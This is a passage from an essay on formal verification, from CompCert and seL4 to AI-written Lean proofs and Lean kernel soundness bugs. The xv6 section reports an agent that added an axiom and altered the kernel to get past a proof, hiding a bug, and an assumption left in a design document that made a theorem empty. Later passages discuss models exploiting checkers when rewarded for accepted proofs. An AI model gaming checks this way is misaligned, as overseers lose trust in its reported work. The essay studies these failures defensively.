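The proof above is about source code, but a processor runs machine code. Let S be the set of runs that the specification permits, P the source program's runs and M the machine code's runs. If the source refines the specification (P ⊆ S) and the machine code refines the source (M ⊆ P), then the machine code refines the specification (M ⊆ S). The same argument can extend to further layers, such as the processor.

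However, source code has no definite runs until someone defines what the language means. Suppose the program's proof uses one definition, which gives the program the runs P₁, and the compiler's proof uses another, which gives it the runs P₂. The proofs then establish P₁ ⊆ S and M ⊆ P₂. Together they imply M ⊆ S if P₂ ⊆ P₁, and the easiest way to ensure that is to use the same definition in both proofs.

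Suppose one team proves the averaging code (a + b) / 2 correct using a definition in which whole numbers have no upper limit, and another team proves a compiler correct using C's definition, in which an unsigned 32-bit sum wraps round. Both proofs are valid, but when a and b are both 2,147,483,648, the compiled code returns zero, and that run is in P₂ but not in P₁.

Numbers without limits are easier to reason about, which makes them tempting to use. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) translates 159 programs from Rust into Lean for models to prove. It replaces most machine integers with unlimited ones, and rounded decimals with exact fractions or real numbers. The paper states that the proofs therefore describe idealised calculations. With unlimited integers, a proof assistant would accept the faulty averaging line.

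### Covering the compiler

CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy led, has a proof that the machine code it produces does only what the source program permits, as long as the source has no undefined behaviour. Anyone who relies on this proof must therefore also prove that their program has no undefined behaviour, such as reading through a null pointer. Donaldson (2026) reports that CompCert's development consists of about 42,000 lines of Coq: 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for definitions of the languages involved, and 32,000 for the proof of correctness.

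CakeML is a verified compiler for a language in the ML family. Its developers ran it on its own source code inside a proof assistant, so their proof also covers the compiler's machine code. CompCert's proof covers only the compiler's source, which ordinary tools then turn into machine code. Thompson's attack used this kind of gap between a compiler's source and its machine code.

A team can also leave the compiler unproved and check each of its outputs, a method called translation validation. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and a proof that the C meets its specification. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein extended this proof to the machine code that GCC produced. Their tools turned the machine code into logical formulas and compared it with the C source function by function, mostly using automatic solvers. The extended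 proof covers the kernel's C code compiled at GCC's first optimisation level and most of it at the second, but not the parts of the kernel written in assembly language.

The two results could be combined because both used the same definition of C. Compiling seL4 with CompCert would have left a gap, since CompCert's proof uses its own definition of C, written in a different proof assistant. The team has to repeat translation validation for every build, and the solvers may fail to match an unfamiliar optimisation even when it is correct. But bugs in GCC that don't affect this particular program do no harm.

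George Necula and Peter Lee developed a third method, proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. The supplier sends machine code with a proof that the code obeys a safety rule, such as never reading outside its own memory. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the code. An early example was a set of filters that select network packets inside an operating system's kernel.

With this method, the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, the compiler or the delivery route. If an intruder alters the code on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the computer rejects the code, or the altered code still obeys the rule. The proof guarantees only that the code obeys this rule, so a filter that stays within its memory may still select the wrong packets.

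### A light switch proved down to the processor

In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) used Coq to verify a whole system as one mathematical object. The system, whose verification chain has four links, is a controller that switches a light on and off in response to network commands.

1. The application and its device drivers, written in a simple language similar to C, meet the specification. Whatever arrives from the network, they exchange only permitted signals with the network card and the light.
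2. The compiler's machine code does only what the source permits, according to a description of the RISC-V instruction set written for software proofs.
3. That description matches a second one, written for hardware proofs.
4. The processor, which works on several instructions at once, behaves as the second description requires.

The third link is missing from the averaging example. Erbsen and colleagues argue that bugs often arise where layers meet, because the developers on each side make slightly different assumptions. If both sides must prove their work correct against the same description, a difference in their assumptions makes a proof fail.

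Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues (2020) started the system in *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* with a commercial RISC-V chip and C code compiled with GCC. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately with proved versions, and showed that the proved hardware ran the conventional software and that the proved software ran on the commercial chip. The proved parts were much simpler than commercial ones, but they had been designed separately, so joining them was a real test of the method.

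The later paper *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures for comparing such work: the number of layers proved together, the variety of tools used, and how little of those tools' code people must trust. The light controller does well on the first measure. The seL4 result also reaches machine code, but it relies on several solvers and translators as well as a proof kernel.

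### Evidence that proofs prevent bugs

Compilers are the best place to compare proved and ordinary software, because researchers have tested both kinds in the same way. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with random programs generated by Csmith. They reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

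In one case, a version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so it returned true. Turning off optimisation reduced the risk, but 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs still appeared. The mistakes were at least independent, in that Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result, whereas programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment sometimes did.

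CompCert had bugs too, but only in its unproved parts. The six that made it produce wrong code were all in the stage that first reads the source, which the proof did not yet cover. Its main developer then extended the proof to more of that stage.

Two others came from the bottom of the chain, where CompCert's proof describes the processor. The description omitted the limit on a 16-bit field that can't hold anything below −32,768, and CompCert produced PowerPC instructions with −44,432 in that field. The assembler rejected the instructions, so no wrong program resulted.

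Yang and colleagues then tested the development version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and never found it generating wrong code. CompCert was the only compiler they tested for which this was true. The test did not cover decimal arithmetic, text strings or recursion, which Csmith's programs lacked at the time. CompCert also does fewer optimisations than GCC, so it has fewer places for bugs. But its optimisations were free of the errors they found in every other compiler, which is good evidence that the proof helped.

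Ordinary compilers still mistranslate programs. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (Shastry, 2026) reports 25 mistranslation bugs found in just over three years of testing. Solidity is a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, where nobody can correct a program after its release and a wrong result may move money.

Almost two thirds of the 25 came from optimisation. In one, a program had an instruction to read byte 1 of the number 31, counting from the left of its 32 bytes. That byte is 0, but the optimiser swapped the two numbers and returned byte 31 of the number 1, which is 1.

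Shastry also warns that a proved optimisation rule can be wrong in practice if the proof ignored side effects. For example, one can easily prove that anything multiplied by zero is zero. But if the value multiplied by zero comes from a function that also makes a payment, a compiler that replaces the whole expression with zero deletes the payment. Here too, the proof and the compiler would be based on different definitions of the language.

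### What AI has done to the cost

Proofs like these used to take years. CompCert took about three person-years and seL4 about twenty, including the tools and research behind it. Donaldson writes that the leading models of late 2025 were much better at writing formal proofs than earlier ones.

*VeriContest*, a benchmark published in May 2026, tests the writing of specifications, code and proofs separately. Its programming-contest problems come with all three, written for Verus, a verifier for Rust. *VeriContest* reports that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and correct specifications for 57.16%. Proof was clearly the main obstacle, since the model proved that the code met the specification in only 13.82% of cases when given both. It completed all three steps for 6.76% of the problems. Multiplying the three rates gives 7.7%, the figure expected if success at each step were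 independent.

In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the specifications and code of all 1,007 VeriContest problems into Lean. By October, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. In a second run, GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, tried every theorem first and Opus proved the 179 it couldn't, for a recorded cost of $643.

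One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program repeatedly takes the last digit of the remaining number and adds it to the end of the result:

| Remaining | Result |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

To prove a loop correct for every number, the agent needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each step. The invariant here is roughly "finishing the reversal from this row gives the right answer". This is true of the first row by definition, and each step preserves it. Nothing remains to reverse in the last row, so the result must be the right answer. Opus found this invariant without seeing the benchmark's own proof and finished in about two minutes.

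The agents did better partly because they could run Lean as often as they liked and correct their mistakes, whereas GPT-5.5 had only one attempt in *VeriContest*. *Eureka* (2026) compares the two approaches on another benchmark, VERINA. General-purpose models proved 10.6% to 19.6% of its problems even with 128 attempts each, while four agent systems that revised their proofs using Lean's feedback all proved at least 84.7%.

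The models have also improved. Serbanuta and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of a sample of ten theorems, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at a medium setting.

| Benchmark | Given to the model | Model and method | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriContest | Description only | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 6.76% |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | Description only | Claude Opus 4.7 in the system of Vempaty and colleagues | 7.79% |
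| VeriContest | Specification and code | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 13.82% |
| VeriContest, translated into Lean | Specification and code | Claude Opus 5.5, agents | 100% |
| AutoSpec | Specification and code | Claude Opus 5.5, agent with up to 100 actions | 73.0% |

The first two rows measure the whole job and the others only the proof, so the rise from 6.76% to 100% doesn't show that models can now do the whole job. Both whole-job results come from models older than Opus 5.5. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), a talk by a physicist who works on AI safety, reports results for an intermediate task, in which people write the specification and a model writes both the code and the proof. Success rates in 2025 were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

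AutoSpec's larger programs are still difficult to prove. Opus 5.5 proved 89.2% of the smaller programs but only 50% of the larger ones, which average 289 lines of Rust and often depend on a named mathematical theorem. The next best model, GPT-6 Sol, proved 18.9% overall. In Opus's successful proofs, the largest tenth of the theorems accounted for almost half of the steps, and these theorems were mainly about loops and recursion.

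### An operating system proved by agents

Contest problems are short and have clear answers. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified a much larger program, xv6, a Unix-like operating system kernel for teaching. They proved its machine code correct against a detailed model of a RISC-V computer, so the guarantee doesn't depend on GCC having compiled it correctly.

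This meant that the proof had to cover GCC's optimisations. For example, the kernel has a table of 360-byte entries, and it finds an entry's number by dividing its distance from the start of the table by 360. Division is slow, so GCC instead shifts the distance right by three bits, which divides it by 8. It then multiplies the result by a constant M, chosen so that 45 × M gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps round. For entry k, the distance is 360k, the shift gives 45k, and 45k × M gives k. The proof shows that this method always gives the right entry number.

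The final theorem describes what a user can see. If someone types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors. This holds for every order in which eight processor cores and the attached devices might act, and after any number of power cuts.

| System | Code proved | Whole proof development | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6,000 lines | 42,000 lines | About 3 person-years |
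| seL4 | 8,700 lines | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | About 1.6 million lines | 102 days, with AI agents |

These projects proved different things, so the table gives only a rough measure of the speed-up. The xv6 proof is so long partly because it covers the hardware in great detail and several user programs, and because agents wrote out steps that people would automate. Tools generated about a fifth of the proof, and agents wrote the rest.

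The two researchers still had plenty to do. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their long paper. The agents were good at proving well-designed statements but poor at designing them. On the file system, for example, they described every operation in terms of individual disk blocks and got stuck until the researchers made them introduce the concepts of files and directories.

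Agents also took shortcuts. One agent couldn't complete a proof, so it changed the kernel and added an axiom, a statement assumed without proof, which hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed. In another case, the theorem about power cuts turned out to be empty, because it assumed the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

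The project found 13 bugs, ten of them in the kernel. One bug shows why separately proved parts need to be joined. Kernel messages and the output of user programs go to the console through the same small queue, and a separate routine adds each. Both routines checked that the queue had room before adding to it, and each had a valid proof, but each proof assumed that its routine alone controlled the queue. If both routines checked when one space was left, both would write and the queue would overflow. The two assumptions could not both hold in the final theorem, so the combined proof failed until the researchers made the routines share a lock.

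### A verified stack for everyone

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura proposes rebuilding the software that everything else depends on, with proofs included. The list starts with cryptography, followed by basic libraries, databases such as SQLite, code that reads messages and file formats, and finally compilers. People would first use Lean to verify existing code, as an agent has begun to do with the compression library zlib, and later rebuild it in Lean itself.

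The proposal relies on a proof kernel of a few thousand lines, with independent versions as a cross-check. The platform would be open source and independent of any single vendor, so that a company selling AI-written code would not also control the tool that checks it. Where a specification is hard to write, people and AI could write a slow program that is obviously correct. AI would then write a fast one and prove that it gives the same results.

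De Moura argues that such components would be safe to combine, because when each has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction". The console bug in xv6 supports the emphasis on a shared specification, because the two routines had valid proofs but incompatible assumptions. Compilers are among the components still to be rebuilt, so proofs about Lean programs won't extend to machine code until someone rebuilds them.

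*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that sells verification work, gives a reason why verification is urgent. Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use such models too, and they need only one bug that the defenders missed. Galois calls a proof "the last patch you need", which is too strong, since a proof rules out only the kinds of attack that its specification covers. Galois also notes that existing proof tools are fragmented and hard to use together, which is a practical obstacle to de Moura's plan.

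### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark, makes the more ambitious proposal of applying the same idea to AI systems themselves. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that people can check.

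The world model has the same role here as the definition of C in the proof of a C compiler. If it leaves out something that matters, the system can do harm even though the proof is valid. A programming language can have an exact definition because people designed it, but nobody has an exact description of a hospital or a city. For an AI system that gives medical advice, the world model would have to cover patients, drugs and the behaviour of doctors.

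Later work has concentrated on software, where the model of the world can be much smaller. In a 2025 talk, Tegmark suggested using the most powerful neural networks to discover algorithms and write them as ordinary programs with proofs, without deploying the networks themselves. He said that a proof checker needs only about 300 lines of Python.

This would work well for a task such as steering a rocket, which is Tegmark's example. It is less clear how it would work for answering questions in plain English, where no one knows how to write the program or the specification. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code, but offers no evidence for this in the talk.

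The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds related work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. In 2026, the programme asked teams to use AI to build security-critical software that was ready for real use and had machine-checked proofs of its main properties. One funded project is Keystone, in which Donaldson and others aim to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once.

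Donaldson points out that this software has an unusually clear specification, because a model's weights and the preceding text mathematically determine its next-token calculation. The specification would still have to define how much rounding is acceptable, as the 2025 fault in Claude's servers showed. The original aim was to show that the model's answers are safe, and a proof that the servers calculate correctly would not show that.

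### Changing programs, parallel programs and vague requirements

In 1979 the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that verification would fail because real programs keep changing. As Donaldson recounts, they saw no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. The seL4 team's experience supported their argument, since adding one feature to the kernel took about a person-year of further proof work.

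Agents have weakened this objection considerably. Even a small change to xv6's source can alter addresses and instructions throughout the machine code, but after each change an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Changes to the specifications were harder. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to make every specification record which processor core was running, it kept rewriting specifications and proofs without finishing. Strengthening the specifications for the "echo" theorem took many rounds of about an hour each.

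Some proofs can also fail when nothing important has changed. Verifiers such as Dafny depend on automatic solvers, which may stop finding a proof after someone renames a variable. Donaldson cites engineers at Amazon Web Services who reported that this had delayed releases. A proof assistant such as Lean avoids much of the problem by recording the steps explicitly. An agent could also repair a broken Dafny proof by trying different hints.

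Concurrency, in which several parts of a program run at once, is difficult because the parts' steps can occur in so many orders. Two parts with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a tester has little control over which one occurs. One bug in xv6 appeared only if a process created a new file and deleted it in the brief time another process took to delete a file. The new file's record on disk then stayed unusable until the next restart.

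Proofs about concurrent code use ownership, a rule that code may change shared data only while it holds the right to do so, for example through a lock. The prover can then consider one part at a time instead of every order in which the parts could run. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were weak at deciding which parts should own which data, but effective once people had decided. Their theorem assumes particular rules for when one core sees another's changes to memory. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will ever respond, so a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it.

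Many programs have no precise specification to prove them against. One option is to specify only part of a program's behaviour. For example, the specification for xv6's internal messages requires some text to appear on the console but leaves its exact form open, because that didn't matter for the theorem.

Another option is to prove the system that runs the program instead of the program itself. xv6 can run an unproved program inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions on what the program can do. Under the theorem, such a program can print anything, but it can't corrupt the kernel or change any file it wasn't given access to. A team could run unread AI-written code this way without specifying what the code should do. If the program ranks job applicants, though, the sandbox protects the computer but doesn't protect applicants from a bad ranking.

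## What a machine-checked proof still takes on trust

xv6's sandbox protects a computer only if the proof's assumptions are true. One of them is that real RISC-V processors behave like the model that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used. Assumptions like this make up the trusted base, the things a guarantee relies on but doesn't check. For a program with a proof in Lean, the trusted base usually has five parts.

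| Part | What it has to do | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and definitions | Describe what people want | The proof is valid but proves something else |
| Proof kernel | Reject every invalid proof | A false statement passes |
| Compiler | Preserve the meaning of the proved code | The machine code does something the proof rules out |
| Runtime and libraries | Manage memory and files as the proof assumes | A correct program crashes or corrupts data |
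| Operating system and hardware | Run the machine code as its definition requires | Any of the above, except a wrong statement |

A team can replace one trusted part with another. The xv6 proof, for example, replaces trust in GCC with trust in a model of the processor. SampCert, a program that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy, has more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean. According to a talk by Lean's developers, Amazon uses it in one of its services, but a custom translator, not Lean's compiler, produces the running code. People therefore have to trust the translator instead of the compiler.

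### A compression library with a proof

zlib is a widely used C library that compresses data without losing any of it. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes how Claude converted it to Lean with little human guidance. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, called lean-zip, and ran zlib's existing tests on it. It then stated the main properties as theorems and proved them. In February 2026 it was still working on a faster version and a proof that this gives the same results.

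The main theorem is that decompression reverses compression:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, if data has fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes.

This covers every compression level and every possible input below the limit, which is 1 gibibyte (GiB).

The input size limit comes from the need to show that the function finishes, not from compression. Proofs in Lean normally concern functions that are certain to finish, and one way to guarantee this is to give a function a maximum number of steps, known as fuel. Claude chose a bound on the input size that was enough to complete the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. With the bound in place, the theorem does not cover a 2 GiB backup, even if the program handles it correctly. A later version, which Lean's developers presented in their talk, lets the caller set the maximum output size and covers any data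 that fits within it.

The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, not damaged or malicious files from elsewhere. It would hold even for a pair of functions that returned their input unchanged. Evidence that lean-zip makes data smaller, or can read files from other programs, has to come from other theorems or tests.

### 106 million attempts to break it

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (2026) had Claude attack lean-zip. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up early if it knew the code had a proof. Claude then fuzzed the code, running it on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times, while tools checked for memory errors. Claude also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib.

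The tests found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using 64-bit addition. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round, as in the faulty averaging program, to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but allowed a read of up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from them. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

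Claude also found a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the figure with the file's actual length. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. No theorem covered the archive reader. Checking the recorded size would have prevented the crash and kept the archive reader from triggering the runtime error this way, though other Lean programs could still have triggered it.

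As with CompCert, the bugs were outside the proved part. But the proofs aren't the only reason the tools found none inside it. Lean itself prevents many kinds of memory error, and even the archive reader, which had no proofs, had no memory error of its own. The tools also checked for crashes and memory errors, not wrong output, so they hardly tested the claim that decompression reverses compression.

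### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which follow a set of rules, called a protocol, to stay in agreement when messages get lost or machines crash. They read and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems with machine-checked proofs.

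| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old saved data before storing the new copy, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed servers to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Protocols | 0 | |

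The team searched specifically for protocol bugs, spent more than eight months on the work, and found none in the three proved systems. Users and developers of four well-known systems without proofs had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the proved systems were research prototypes, whereas large teams had built the other four, which had many complex features and many users. But the absence of protocol bugs is still good evidence that the proofs worked.

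They explain it as a form of redundancy. A bug in proved code survives only if the specification or a tool has a matching fault that hides it, whereas one mistake is enough to cause a bug in code outside the proof. The connecting code was typically a few hundred lines, but it contained most of the bugs (11). IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved parts, had none of these.

One of the 11 did occur in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a proved program. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

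Researchers tested IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer recognised repeated requests. The verifier still accepted the program. In a payment system, this change could let a repeated message charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification left this out and did not consider it a bug, since they understood the required property differently.

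The fault in the tools was more alarming because it let any program pass. IronFleet's build tool ran the verifier but read only the first message of its output. The message reporting a prover crash came later, so the tool missed it and reported success. The prover did crash, because the package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. Sanity checks that give the verifier a program it should reject can catch faults like this.

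### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

None of these bugs were in a proof checker's kernel, the core part that checks proofs. But in the summer of 2026, people working with AI found several bugs in Lean's kernel.

The best-known case concerned the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, the numbers are 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", made with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

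Three days later, Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. A contradiction is enough to prove anything. For instance, if 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number is zero. The developers published a fix within an hour of the report.

De Moura explains the fault in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users can define a type of data in terms of itself. For example, a folder might consist of a name and a list of folders. The kernel converts such a definition to a simpler form and checks the result. If the container (here, the list) had a parameter that none of its fields used, the parameter disappeared in the conversion and the kernel never checked it, so someone could put an invalid expression there. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, catches this mistake. But a Lean file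 can also contain code that runs during checking and can send a definition straight to the kernel.

nanoda did check the missing parameter, but it had a different bug. It failed to verify one of the type names in an expression that extracts a field from a record. Jeremy Chen had already reported this, and nanoda's developers had fixed it, but the disproof passed a version that was a week old. The expression that Lean's kernel overlooked was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

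Brossard's security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), notes that the false disproof appeared to use no axioms, so listing its assumptions did not reveal the problem. The advisory quotes de Moura's reaction: "This is going to keep happening." Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

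A proof assistant can accept a bad proof even when its kernel is working correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* gives an example short enough to fit in a screenshot. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. It is true, and Anthropic has published a real Lean proof of 13 million lines.

It relies on a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Suppose someone asks for one byte far beyond the end of the text "a truly marvelous proof". The function's definition in Lean's logic gives an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text.

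Lean normally calculates from the definitions, but its faster option, native evaluation, runs the compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom. Using both methods on the same request lets Lean prove the false statement that the empty text equals the text "a truly marvelous proof". Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction, as would its negation.

The kernel correctly checked that the conclusion follows from the axiom, but the axiom was false because the compiled code disagreed with the definition. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms, and this proof had a fourth with "native_decide" in its name, so anyone who looked at the list could see that the result depended on compiled code.

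Listing a proof's axioms protects a running program less well. Suppose someone used the function's definition to prove that a program never shows more text than a user requested. The proof wouldn't need native evaluation, so its list of axioms would look normal. But the program would run the function's compiled version, which could differ from the definition and show the whole text. The gap between two definitions of a language can therefore exist even inside a system designed for both proofs and programs.

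### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

Lean's manual now treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends progressively stronger checks. Two blue ticks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted a proof, but they appear even if the proof uses an earlier theorem whose own proof is unfinished. Listing the axioms the proof depends on reveals this problem. For proofs from an untrusted source, the manual recommends a tool called comparator.

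1. Someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem and its definitions but gives no proof.
2. Comparator builds the submitted "solution" in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data, so that code in the solution can't interfere with the later steps.
3. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, is the same in both files.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
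5. It gives the exported proof to Lean's kernel or, with a stricter setting, to several kernels.

Lean allows a file to change its own notation, so a submitted theorem may not mean what it appears to mean. Step 3 catches this. Step 4 would have stopped the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a similar check would have caught the agent in the xv6 project that added an axiom to get past a difficult proof. Neither step stops the Collatz disproof, which exploits the kernel.

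People still have to write or read the challenge file, and sometimes the solution has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Lean's *Comparator* documentation gives the example of asking whether a conjecture is true. The solution must supply a statement X and a proof that X is equivalent to the conjecture, and X is meant to be simply "true" or "false". But a solution can define X as the conjecture itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, much as the verifier in Maji's study accepted a program that called its own specification. The documentation therefore recommends a further check of such definitions, possibly by a person.

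Comparator also depends on its own code, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware.

### Several kernels

Running a second kernel resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, in that a false proof must pass both. Two programs with unrelated bugs would rarely fail together on random inputs, but an attacker can choose the input and try to write one proof that exploits a bug in each kernel, as the Collatz disproof did. Lean's release notes for the July fix warned of this and urged people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

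Kernels also need to be written independently, because extra kernels add little protection if they copy the same mistake. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling such types was translated from the official code.

Since the Collatz case, OpenAI's Daniel Selsam has used the company's internal models to find three more ways to make Lean accept a contradiction. Lean's release notes for August 2026 describe them.

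| Fault | Did nanoda have it too? |
|---|---|
| The kernel's answer about whether two expressions were equal depended on earlier questions | No |
| The kernel wrongly treated some badly formed expressions as ordinary data | Yes, it accepted the same false proof |
| A 32-bit counter in the runtime overflowed and corrupted the kernel's memory | No |

The kernel's test for equality never accepts an unequal pair, but it sometimes rejects an equal one. The equality fault arose because the kernel saved time by grouping expressions that had passed the test. If A matched B and B matched C, the kernel then treated A and C as equal, even if a direct test would have failed. A specially constructed proof used this inconsistency to create a definition whose parts contradicted each other. The developers replaced the groups with a record of individual pairs.

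The counter fault shows that parts of the trusted base depend on one another. The official kernel uses the runtime that Gopinathan found to be faulty, so an error in memory management can become an error in logic. The fault could occur only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean also relied on a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and older versions of that library had bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. A checker that uses neither the runtime nor the library avoids these faults.

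The developers have also added checks to limit the damage from future bugs. According to the September release notes, the kernel now rechecks some of the rules it generates and rejects calculations with enormous numbers unless the user raises the limit.

By December 2026, Lean came with five kernels, two of which had proofs of correctness. Such a proof rules out many programming errors, but people still have to trust its statement and whatever checked it. More kernels are available through Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test site. In late November it listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, and had 97 invalid proofs for testing them. Nine checkers accepted at least one of these proofs. The official kernel and nanoda accepted none, but known bugs in both had already been fixed, so this doesn't show how they would handle a new attack.

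### Less to inspect, more pressure on what remains

Proofs reduce the amount of code people have to inspect. Someone who relies on lean-zip can inspect the theorem, the archive reader and Lean's runtime instead of the compression code. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the connecting code was a small part of the whole. The kernel is small too, and many programs share it, so one fix helps all of them.

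But AI can now search these remaining parts intensively for bugs. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July, GPT-5.6 Sol helped find a kernel bug a few days before the Collatz disproof. Comparator already blocked it, because the exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel. The release notes for version 4.33.0, less than three weeks later, list fixes for five faults that made Lean unsound, meaning it could accept false proofs. Two of them could get past comparator if it used only the official kernel.

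The kernel bugs that Kumar and Selsam exploited required deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician writing an ordinary proof would be very unlikely to trigger them. An AI agent might construct such input if its training rewarded it for getting proofs accepted. The agents that exploited faulty tests in the studies by Vaid and others had a similar incentive.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two people who work with formal methods. One of them, Max, is betting that, within a year of September 2026, someone will publish a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator and takes experts at least 48 hours to expose. He expects AI companies to train models on Lean, and argues that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat. He thinks some of the bugs OpenAI reported may have been found that way, though he has no direct evidence.

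Thomas, who writes extensions for Lean, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but is betting that experts will expose a bad proof sooner. He argues that an exploit usually looks normal only when examined in certain ways. For example, Lean rejects the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof before it reaches the kernel if someone writes it as ordinary source code. He worries more about exploits hidden in very large proofs, since models can produce a hundred million lines.

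Thomas's argument depends on experts having a reason to look. They would examine a disproof of a famous conjecture at once, but may never look at a proof that a company's billing program is correct. The automatic checks would then have to catch the exploit by themselves, so comparator and several up-to-date kernels matter more for such programs than for a famous theorem.

Even so, mistakes in the statement or the surrounding code are probably a more common danger than kernel exploits, because they don't require an attacker. Kernel bugs are also easier to recover from, since a team can recheck all its saved proofs once the kernel is fixed. According to the Arena's figures, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and the fastest checker takes about one minute. Rechecking doesn't help if the theorem's statement was wrong,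 because a correct kernel will accept the same proof again.

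## Automated review, spot checks and tool certification in place of human reading

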